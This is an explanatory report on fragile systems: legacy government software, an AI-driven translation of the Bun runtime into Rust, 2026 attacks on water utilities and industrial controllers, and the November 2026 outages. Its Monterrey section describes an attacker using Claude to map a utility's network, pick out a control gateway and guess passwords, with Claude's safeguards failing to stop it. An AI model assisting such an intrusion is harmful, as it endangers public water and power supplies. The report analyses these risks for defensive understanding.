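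Agencies replace such systems slowly. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and CGI (2026), a contractor that sells modernisation work, points out that agencies had finished modernising only three by July 2025. In April 2026 members of the House introduced a bill that would make agencies list every legacy system they use and plan what to do with each.

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems (GAO, 2025). A government fund for replacing old systems had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that 11 of those projects had saved money so far, $13.5 million in total. Expected savings from 24 projects total $1.06 billion, but most of that is still a forecast.

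### Tainter's diminishing returns

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter made the best-known general case for worrying about complexity in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as new offices, rules, specialists and equipment, and each addition needs upkeep every year afterwards. People tend to choose the easiest and most effective solutions first, so later ones take more resources for the same benefit. Eventually upkeep takes so much that a society has little in reserve when a shock arrives, and a simpler way of life starts to look attractive. Tainter used "collapse" to mean a rapid loss of social complexity, which is broader than a loss of services.

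Suppose each new rule in a benefit system costs $1 million a year to maintain. The first rule prevents $10 million of fraud and the tenth prevents $1.1 million. The tenth is still worth having in ordinary times. But with ten rules, the agency pays $10 million a year for upkeep, and its programmers must check the rules against one another whenever Congress changes something. The tenth rule could easily do more harm in a crisis than it prevented in the years before.

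Federal spending on old systems is weak evidence for Tainter's theory, although it resembles the burden of upkeep he describes. Anyone who owns a lot of working equipment spends most of the budget on running it. To show diminishing returns, GAO would need figures on what each extra dollar of upkeep buys. Complexity can also decrease. Navarrete estimates that a program in a modern language needs about half as many lines as the same program in COBOL, so a state that replaces its system may have less code to understand.

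The most convincing reply to the claim that expertise is shrinking is that nobody ever understood the whole system, as Rochlin and colleagues found on aircraft carriers. A repair needs someone who knows the broken part and is available to work on it.

### An expert for every part

A simple calculation shows how demanding that condition is. Suppose a service has n essential parts, and for each one the probability that an expert is available when needed is p. If availability is independent from part to part, then

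probability that every part has an expert = pⁿ.

With 50 parts and p = 0.99, the service has all of its experts 61 per cent of the time. At p = 0.98, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Each part's manager would hardly notice the change, but the service is now more likely than not to be missing at least one expert. With 100 parts and p = 0.99, the figure is 37 per cent, so doubling the number of parts does about as much harm as doubling the chance that each expert is missing.

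Some parts do have only one expert. Logic interviewed a man who had been the lead developer "on a team of one" for over thirty years, for the system that tracks appeals by US military veterans. If every part had two experts, each available 98 per cent of the time and independently of the other, the service would be fully covered 98 per cent of the time instead of 36.

The independence assumption is doubtful because many states turned to the same retired programmers in the same weeks of 2020. Suppose, at the other extreme, that one contractor employs all 50 experts and is unavailable 2 per cent of the time. The service then has all 50 experts 98 per cent of the time and none for the rest. The average number of missing experts is the same as before, but they are all missing at once.

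The formula also exaggerates the danger in most failures, because it calculates the chance of having experts on all 50 parts when only a few have broken. If three parts need repair and p is 0.98, the chance of having all three experts is 94 per cent. A missing expert usually just delays the repair, since someone can be found or can learn the part in weeks or months. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody can learn the part or build a substitute.

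### AI as a stand-in for missing experts

AI could plausibly reverse the shortage, because a language model can read both COBOL and newer languages and would remain available after experienced programmers retire. It could explain an old program to a young employee, find every place where a rule appears, or translate the whole program. In the example with 50 parts, suppose p, the chance that a part has an expert available, is 0.98, and a model can fill in for a missing expert half the time. The chance that a part has no help falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance that all 50 parts have help rises from 36 per cent back to 61 per cent. But if all the parts depend on the same model, its mistakes and outages can affect all of them at once.

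A model also has only the information in the code and documents. Some of what an expert knows was never written down, such as why a strange exception exists or which overnight job always needs a restart. A model can produce a plausible answer about these things, but it may be wrong.

Before AI, replacing a large old system was slow and expensive. According to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018), the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and a reported US$750 million moving its core software off COBOL. The same article reports that the US Social Security Administration had about 60 million lines of COBOL in 2014.

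### The Bun port

The most detailed test so far of AI for translating code involved a much newer program. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun from Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is assessing his employer's product.

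The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others, which were given only the changes, looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The copies divided up the roughly 16,000 compiler errors from the first complete version, then moved on to Bun's existing tests. When Sumner first ran these on the project's shared test machines, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23.

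The whole job took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed a year, with no time for other improvements to Bun, and would never have started. If he is right, AI made it practical to do a job that was possible before but that nobody would have paid for.

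The best evidence that the translation worked is the test suite, which existed before the port and makes more than a million checks. Sumner reports that every test passed on all six platforms and that nobody removed or skipped any. Prisma (2026), which runs its customers' applications on Bun, had trouble in the old version with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. It tested the new version and found both faults gone. Prisma was launching a product on Bun at the time, but it tested for the faults itself.

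Other claims for the port are weaker. Sumner reports that Bun became 2 to 5 per cent faster and about 20 per cent smaller on Linux and Windows. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, replies that Zig also supported the technique behind the extra speed, and that much of the reduction in size came from separate work the team could have done earlier. Kelley isn't neutral either, since he created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner's team. Sumner's account partly supports him on size, because it credits several changes besides the translation.

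Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line of Zig both checked a condition and updated a list. The Rust version put that line inside a kind of check that the compiler removes from the finished product, so the update ran in the developers' test builds but not in the finished product. In another, Claude had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

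Mistakes like these would be hard to spot in a benefit system. COBOL normally calculates money in exact decimals, while many newer languages use binary approximations by default. A translation that overlooked this difference could underpay some claimants by a cent without causing a crash.

### Who understands the result?

Sumner answers that anyone who understood the Zig version of Bun also understands the Rust version, because he chose a mechanical translation that follows the original closely. He read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig and checked that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching real discrepancies, but he didn't read all of the million or so lines that the port added. Liu (2026), a programmer writing soon after the port, objects that code no one on the team has fully read is a black box to its maintainers, however good the tests are.

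Kelley asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to catch everything in a million unreviewed lines. Tests written for the old version can show that the new one behaves the same way in the cases they cover, but not that either version is correct in other cases. The tests missed all 19 regressions.

Sumner's answer also becomes weaker after the day of the translation, because he plans to rework the Rust until it looks like ordinary Rust, and each change will make knowledge of the Zig version less useful. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted about 15,800 changes in one month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen is a frustrated user, and his complaints about missed release dates don't bear on who understands the code,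 but his count does. If it is typical, people are writing only a small part of what they will later have to repair. The first stable release came out on 20 August, and Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced another 166 fixes in October, though that number doesn't show how many of the faults the port caused.

State unemployment systems would be harder to rewrite with AI than Bun was. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work. Sumner points out that Bun's tests were also in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check either version. Of Gergely's three requirements, the money is the easiest to find. Bun's port cost about 31 cents a line, and at that price Wisconsin's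 8.6 million lines would cost about $2.7 million. But many of the engineers who wrote the old benefit systems have retired, and a system that programmers have patched for 50 years is unlikely to have a million automated checks.

A faithful translation also preserves what people already understand about a program but adds little to that understanding. If nobody at an agency knows why a COBOL program does what it does, a line-by-line copy in Java will be just as mysterious. The copy is still useful because more people can read Java, so more people could learn the system.

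An agency could supply some of the missing tests by running several years of old claims through both the old and new systems and comparing every payment. AI would be useful for doing this and for tracing the differences to their causes. The comparison would show whether the new system follows the old rules, but that would have been little help in March 2020, when Congress wrote new ones. Someone would still have had to decide what the new rules meant for 50 years of exceptions, and to notice if a model had got them wrong. Agencies would need to keep training people to do that, particularly if relying on AI weakens the skill.

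## AI-assisted attacks on water utilities and industrial controllers in 2026

Language models can help an intruder understand a waterworks, just as they can help a new employee understand an old benefit program. In January 2026 an attacker with no apparent knowledge of industrial equipment used Anthropic's Claude inside the network of a Mexican water utility. Claude identified a possible route to the control system, but the attempt to use that route failed. Later that year other attackers stopped a water treatment plant in Minnesota, overheated freezers across France and reportedly shut down a British power plant. Those attacks did more damage, but nobody has shown that they involved AI.

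### The intrusion at Monterrey

The utility provides water and drainage services to the Monterrey metropolitan area. The attack on it was part of a campaign against nine Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit, the security company that investigated the campaign, found that the unknown attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizen records and compromised thousands of servers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The attacker used AI tools for most of the technical work but broke into several of the organisations by hand.

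Gambit had recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, the industrial security company, to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items from this collection, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data and write up the results in Spanish.

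Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office and the plant's equipment and lets staff monitor and control that equipment. The attacker had not been looking for such a server and had given Claude no background on industrial systems, but Claude identified the software as a gateway to the plant and rated it an important target. This happened within hours of the attacker entering the network. Dragos says the same mapping takes people considerably longer by hand.

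Claude then read the supplier's documentation and tried to log in by guessing the password. None of the guesses worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control system. Even with the right password, the attacker could not have cut off Monterrey's water without learning which pumps and valves mattered and how the staff would respond. The attackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine spent months acquiring that kind of knowledge.

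Dragos concluded that the models supplied no new capability specific to industrial systems. The main tool ran to 17,000 lines, but Claude had built it from publicly available techniques. Claude did speed up the attack. When a tool failed, Claude revised it and the attacker tried again, so work that would traditionally have taken days or weeks took hours. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in recommending more monitoring, which it does. Its finding that AI added no new industrial capability is more persuasive because it runs against that interest.

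Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The Monterrey attack supports only part of that claim. The attacker did not need such knowledge to find the gateway, but did not get far enough to test whether AI could supply the knowledge needed to run or damage the plant.

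Without AI, this attacker would probably have taken the utility's records and ignored the gateway. An experienced industrial attacker would have recognised the server without help. AI therefore seems to have led to an attempt on a control system that would not otherwise have happened, but the attempt used a familiar route and failed.

### The advisory on Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI against programmable logic controllers made by Siemens. The agencies do not name the attackers, who look for controllers that anyone can reach over the internet and that run outdated software or lack proper passwords. They then use AI-written programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and alter data on the devices.

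The agencies think the attackers are probably gathering information and testing their tools so that they can disrupt services later. The advisory describes no destructive attack. It lists serious harms, including damaged equipment and failures that spread between connected systems, but only as possible results of exploiting a badly protected controller. The NSA press release (2026) uses the same conditional wording.

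The advisory says AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools of this kind. It does not state how much time is saved, how many sites were affected, or how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, though they may have good reasons to keep that last point secret. The claim could mean that a month's work now takes a day or that a week's work now takes four days, and the first would justify much more alarm.

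The attackers rely on old, known flaws, and the agencies' main advice is to install existing updates, set passwords and take the controllers off the internet. These steps make a utility much safer, whether a person or an AI model wrote the attacker's tools. Some owners don't know they need to do this, because an outside contractor set up the remote access.

Attackers had also done more than this without any reported help from AI. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, part of the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began a campaign against controllers in the United States. It compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their programs with its own (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The devices were reachable from the internet and had default passwords,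 according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises*.

### The attacks on US water systems

The joint advisory that describes the 2023 campaign mainly covers a newer one. Since at least March 2026, an Iranian-affiliated group has disrupted controllers at US water, energy and local government sites, probably in response to the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Some victims had to interrupt operations and lost money. At one site, the attackers left the control program working but overrode the part that kept the plant within safe limits. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become dangerous without warning to the operators. This was a deliberate version of the alarm loss that FirstEnergy's operators suffered by accident in 2003.

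On 26 and 27 July attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). In the town of Braham, an operator discovered on a Monday morning that a pump at the treatment plant had stopped, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, also credit the tower with maintaining the supply.

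Braham's water reserve would have lasted two days, about 32 times as long as the repair took. To cut off the town's water, the attackers would have had to keep the plant down for that long while staff with a working backup tried to restart it. In Plymouth's larger system, the attackers reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected the controllers and ran the equipment by hand.

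Attacks elsewhere did more damage. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, reports in its newsletter that more than 100 US water facilities were attacked in July. Some had flooding or low pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that attackers changed passwords to lock operators out, which led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods.

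US intelligence agencies think Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Minnesota officials said the attackers had gained access to different sites in similar ways, but did not say how. None of these accounts includes evidence that the attackers used AI.

### The French refrigerators

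On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in about 700 French shops and food businesses and turned them into heaters. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026) reports that at least 15 fires broke out and that the same hackers caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants.

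Estimates of the damage are hard to reconcile. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of tens of millions of euros in one day, and its parent company said that attackers had hit 300 of its shops. Even €20 million would be about €67,000 per shop. But an Intermarché manager in Normandy told The Business Times (*French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*) that he had thrown out €3,000 of food and had his equipment running again later the same day. Either his losses were unusually small, or the total includes much more than spoiled food. About 93 per cent of French supermarkets were unaffected, so most people could still buy food nearby.

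Many of the victims had very weak protection. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that a scan by the security company IPinfo, a few days before the attack, found 1,331 control pages for refrigeration systems made by Danfoss open to the internet in France, more than in the rest of the world combined. About 85 per cent had known security flaws, including 527 older controllers that Danfoss no longer supported. The share with flaws was almost the same in other countries, so France seems to have stood out because it had so many systems online, not because its shops were unusually careless about updates.

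France blamed an Iranian unit called Shahid Kaveh, which the US government considers the same group as CyberAv3ngers. If that is right, a group that compromised at least 75 devices in its 2023 campaign disrupted hundreds of sites in one night three years later. AI may explain the growth, but a simpler explanation is that the shops used similar equipment, so a method that worked in one would work in many others. Cybersecurity experts thought the attack looked easy, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. That article mentions AI only as background to early speculation about who was responsible. French investigators published evidence about the attackers' language, servers and earlier operations, and press accounts of their report do not mention AI.

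### The British power plant

Even less is public about the British case. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Telegraph that the attack shut the plant down for four days in July and was linked to Iran. The government has not identified the plant or explained how the attackers got in, so it is not publicly known whether they used AI. The energy department said that the wider electricity system was never at risk, as Mint's *Iran-linked hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* reports.

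The Center for AI Safety lists the British plant among suspected uses of AI by Iranian hackers, but the evidence linking the shutdown to AI is indirect. The US advisory on Siemens controllers described AI-written tools without naming the attackers, and experts told Axios that one Iranian-backed group was reasonably likely to be responsible for both that activity and the British shutdown. Even if they are right, the group may not have used AI to attack the plant.

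The plant may matter more as a sign of how many cyber incidents go uncounted. A government source told The Telegraph that operators of important generators must report cyber incidents by law, but that this plant was far below the threshold. According to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, the source called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". If other small plants were attacked, there may be no public record, so it is hard to tell whether such attacks became more common as AI improved.

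### Old weaknesses and less work

Some of the attackers in these cases are known to have used AI and others did physical damage, but none is known to have done both. Anyone who thinks AI only extends an old dependence can point to this. They can also point out that passwords, updates or disconnection would have stopped many of the attacks, and that Iranian hackers had already demonstrated the basic method in 2023.

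AI use is hard to detect from the outside, so the lack of confirmation should lower one's estimate of AI's role only a little. A stopped pump looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the code that stopped it. Gambit knew what Claude had done at Monterrey because Gambit had the attacker's files. Investigators who publish nothing about AI may have found no sign of it, or may have lacked the material that would show it.

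Another argument is that AI makes small utilities worth attacking for the first time. The Foundation for American Innovation, in an analysis summarised by the Center for AI Safety, points out that US wastewater treatment is spread across many separate facilities. Human hackers would need a great deal of time to attack them one by one, and each success would affect few people. AI can automate much of the search and intrusion, so an attacker can target many facilities at once.

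The French attack shows that hundreds of small targets can be worth attacking even without AI if they use the same equipment. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to work out how to attack each kind of controller, and can then repeat the attack on others of the same kind with almost no extra work. Attacking 700 sites would take about 20 days if they all used the same controller, but 14,000 days, or 38 years, if each used a different one.

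If AI cut the 20 days to one, the identical sites would take a day, but a patient attacker could already have managed them. The varied sites would take 700 days, which 24 copies of a model working at once could reduce to about a month, making a hopeless project practical. The twentyfold saving is hypothetical, and Dragos reported savings of roughly that size only for the time spent writing tools, which is one part of an attack. If AI brings savings across the whole attack, they will matter most for utilities that variety used to protect.

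The Monterrey intrusion fits this account. A mixture of equipment normally means an attacker must work to understand an unfamiliar network, and Claude did that work quickly. Thapa and colleagues count speed among the few dangers that are new with AI, and Monterrey is evidence for this. Faster mapping also leaves a utility less time to discover an intruder in the office network before the intruder tries to reach the plant.

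The 2026 cases suggest that AI made a known kind of attack easier, most of all for attackers who lacked industrial knowledge. None of them shows a way to cause failure that people could not have used without AI.

### When more attackers alone would change the risk

Cheaper attacks should attract more attackers, but this can have a large or small effect depending on how many weak targets there are. Suppose each attacker has a probability q of hitting a particular controller in a given year, independently of the others. With N attackers,

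probability that someone hits the controller = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is 1 per cent, ten attackers give a probability of 9.6 per cent and twenty give 18.2 per cent, so doubling their number nearly doubles the risk. Going from 200 to 400 attackers raises the risk only from 87 to 98 per cent, because the first 200 have already reached most of the weak controllers.

The situation before October 2026 looked more like the case with few attackers. Of the 1,331 French control pages, 1,019 had been open at the same internet address since at least the end of March. For six months, anyone who wanted to sabotage French supermarkets had an easy way to do it, but no attack on this scale took place, apparently because few people were willing to carry one out.

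AI adds attackers only where a lack of skill was holding them back. The French attack was apparently easy, so the attackers probably lacked a motive, rather than skill, until the war with Iran. AI should make more difference to targets with moderate protection. For example, if five groups are willing and able to attack such targets, another 200 are willing but unable, and AI lets a tenth of the 200 succeed, the number of capable groups rises from five to 25. If only ten groups are willing but unable, it rises from five to six. The effect depends heavily on how many such groups there are, and nobody has a good count.

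Taiwanese researchers found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers could launch more than twice as many attacks with AI as before, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Center for AI Safety. The hackers mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and less likely to refuse harmful requests. The figure covers attacks in general, successful or not, so it doesn't show that damage to infrastructure doubled.

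More attacks on small utilities would usually cause only more small outages. Where a water tower can supply the town during repairs, as in Braham, an attack doesn't interrupt service. But towns that lose water depend on limited help from elsewhere.

Suppose a region has enough tankers to supply five towns at once, and each successful attack leaves one town without water for two days. If successful attacks come at random, averaging one every two days, then one town on average is without water at any time. The region runs short of tankers when more than five towns are without water, which happens about 0.06 per cent of the time, or five hours a year. If the number of successful attacks doubles, the average rises to two towns, and the region runs short 1.7 per cent of the time, or six days a year. Doubling the attacks therefore doubles the total time towns spend without water, but increases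 the time without enough tankers 28-fold.

Once attacks are frequent enough that several towns need the same tankers and crews at once, more attackers alone can therefore raise the risk of a serious shortage much faster than they raise the average loss. When attacks are less frequent, more attackers mostly add repair bills. Even six towns without water would be a much smaller failure than a regional collapse, and smaller still than the week-long blackout for 100 million people that GovAI considered.

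Attackers can also coordinate the timing of their attacks. The Minnesota attackers hit more than 30 systems in two days, and officials judged the attacks coordinated, though they could not say whether one group was behind them all. A single organised group can exhaust a region's reserves even if the number of attackers doesn't grow. AI may therefore affect the risk of collapse more by helping capable groups, for example to adapt one attack to many kinds of equipment, than by bringing in beginners.

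### Using the same tools for defence

Claude's work at Monterrey would have been just as useful to the utility. An engineer could have asked a model to survey the office network, identify the server that connected to the plant and report that only a single password protected it. Small utilities with no security specialist have the most to gain from this, as do attackers with no industrial knowledge, because the model supplies expertise they lack.

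But finding a weakness is often easier than getting someone to fix it. IPinfo had already located the exposed French refrigeration systems without breaking into any of them. Better detection would have helped in September only if someone had contacted the shops and persuaded them to act. By 14 October, two days after the attack, owners had disconnected all but 316 of the 1,331 systems, after leaving them open for months. Even such a public warning did not persuade everyone, and a second wave of attacks reached refrigeration systems in at least 11 European countries in early November.

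Attackers also have an advantage in scale. The Hill, quoted by the Center for AI Safety, observes that they search thousands of systems for the same flaw at once, while defenders fix one device at a time. An AI tool can prepare or explain an update, but somebody has to schedule the downtime and check that the plant still works. Operators of the 527 French controllers that Danfoss no longer supported could, in practice, only replace or disconnect them.

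AI could be more useful after an attacker has changed a controller's program. The Siemens advisory recommends checking controllers against a trusted copy. Ordinary software can detect a difference, but a part-time operator may not know whether it matters. A model could identify, for instance, that a changed line disables a high-pressure alarm. It would need to analyze the program itself, because attackers in the 2026 campaign also falsified operators' displays. A model that relied on those displays would report that everything was normal, as an AI monitor using data from FirstEnergy's failing servers might have done in 2003.

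Some defences need no AI. The joint advisory on Iranian attacks recommends that owners of Rockwell controllers turn a physical switch to the "run" position, which blocks remote changes to the program. An attacker cannot move the switch remotely, even with a better AI model. The US government has also started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas to find and fix weaknesses at water facilities, and intends to extend it nationally if it succeeds.

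AI companies can refuse harmful requests and close accounts, but Claude's safeguards did not prevent the Monterrey intrusion. DeepSeek's popularity with Chinese hackers also suggests that attackers will switch to a more permissive model if they have to. Refusals may still deter beginners, who are less able to work around them.

Recovery depends on local staff, whatever tools the attacker used. As with substations, a broad enough attack can create more work than a fixed number of repair crews can handle, but towns that can restore their own backups, as Braham did, can all recover at the same time. Running equipment by hand gives them time to do this, but it takes people away from other work, and a small utility may be able to keep it up for days but not months.

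## The outages of November 2026 and the rush to patch flaws found by AI

Installing updates promptly would have stopped some of the attacks on shops and water utilities. But a patch, a software change that fixes a flaw, can itself cause a failure. In November 2026 several US officials suspected that patches were causing failures on a large scale, because AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could safely fix them.

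Systems at four large organisations failed within six days. Microsoft's email and office services went down on Thursday 12 November. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States. Payments at JPMorgan Chase slowed on Monday, and on Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Mother Jones pointed out that week that only the NSA failure had an explicit public link to AI.

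### Microsoft 365

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). British hospitals cancelled some operations and went back to paper records. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion.

If all of the roughly 430 million Microsoft 365 users had been without email throughout the outage, the loss would have been about 10 billion service-hours, more than twice the upper limit for the 2003 blackout. The harm was surely much smaller than that ratio suggests. People could still telephone, Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, and all the delayed email eventually arrived, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Service-hours are therefore a poor way to compare a day without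 email with a day without power, although they work well for comparing two blackouts.

Microsoft's explanation changed as its engineers learned more. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that the company first blamed heavy load, then said hours later that traffic had not risen and that servers had dropped out. Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president, later described three problems that had coincided, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026).

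In July Microsoft released a fix for the software on its gateway servers, which pass users' traffic on to email and other services. The fix contained a defect that could freeze a busy server. Microsoft released it in stages over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months, Lamanna said in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect did less harm. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service.

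With 14 per cent of the servers missing, each of the others had to carry about 16 per cent more traffic than usual (1 ÷ 0.86), before counting the Teams traffic. When some servers froze, Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to the rest, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The remaining servers would have needed to carry more than five times their normal load. Power moved from failed lines to working ones in much the same way in Ohio in 2003. Microsoft had built barriers between groups of servers to contain a cascade, but a separate fault stopped the barriers from working.

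Recovery was slow because the backlog of waiting requests could freeze each restored server again. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a bad change were also little help, because this one had been in place worldwide for months. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction and restart them again.

The outage did start with a fix, but Microsoft had not rushed it. A staged release would have contained CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, because the affected computers crashed immediately. Staging gave Microsoft little protection, because its defect appeared only under an unusual mix of load and hardware. Microsoft also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. These findings come from the company's own report rather than an outside investigation, but they are easier to believe because they reflect badly on its testing and design.

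### The ground stop

A private telecommunications network carries air traffic controllers' radio calls and radar data between sites. L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and runs the network for the FAA. The company has been replacing copper lines with fibre and installing new routers, the devices that direct data across a network. Many of the old routers date from 2001 and were due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).

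The most detailed account of the accident comes from Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, who testified to a House committee on 1 December (MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). Technicians first tried to install a new router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, and failed. One technician returned on 13 November. An undetected fault in the main fibre line made the router hard to configure, and the technician, in Bedford's words, "ultimately forced it through". That set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

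The FAA reported about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk. That is only 200 to 250 a second, and a modern network can typically handle hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The FAA's 25-year-old routers became unstable. A second new router, at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, had been there for about three weeks, but the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said it began flooding the network too when the El Dorado router came on. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reported in mid-November that investigators did not yet know why.

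From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The problem affected both main and backup lines, though some radio and radar kept working throughout. The FAA stopped departures at 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m., after L3Harris had blocked both sites and the network had stabilised. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Travel Noire (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and more than 1.5 million passengers affected.

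L3Harris was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon because the FAA expected little to go wrong. Work is usually done by day at remote sites and at night at major facilities. Duffy told senators that his department had thought of El Dorado as a place with "limited to no impact on the national airspace", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. But the site's router could send messages across the whole network.

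Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* reports that the FAA had tested the router for a year and that 68 earlier installations had gone well. This record was also reassuring, but 68 good installations are weak evidence of safety. If each one had a 1 per cent chance of causing a flood, there would still be about an even chance of completing 68 without one, and a programme of 3,600 routers would cause about 36 floods. Senate Democrats believed that L3Harris had installed about 400 of more than 3,600, a figure that may include new routers from another maker (The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026)).

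The ground stop resembles Perrow's normal accidents. A faulty line, a difficult installation, a broadcasting feature and old routers combined in a way nobody had planned for, and the flood travelled over a backup line. But like the CrowdStrike outage, it doesn't meet Perrow's strict definition, because the failed attempt in October was a warning and continuing with a router that would not configure properly was an avoidable risk.

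Accidents like this happened long before anyone could have blamed AI. In 2009 a technician at Harris, which later merged with another company to form L3Harris, misconfigured a router, which led to an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). In January 2023 contractors accidentally deleted files from the system that sends safety notices to pilots, and the FAA halted departures nationwide for about 90 minutes (Schaper, 2023, *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*). In September 2025 flights at Dallas's two main airports stopped for about five hours. American Airlines said that two cut fibre cables had disabled both the main and backup data paths, and the FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked (CBS News, *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours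 long ground stop*).

### Who was at fault?

The FAA, its contractor and the router's maker disagree about what went wrong. Duffy told senators on 2 December that "this was our vendor's error". He said L3Harris had configured and placed a working router so that messages looped, and he admitted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. Bedford put more weight on the faulty fibre line and said the episode had exposed a design flaw in the network, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

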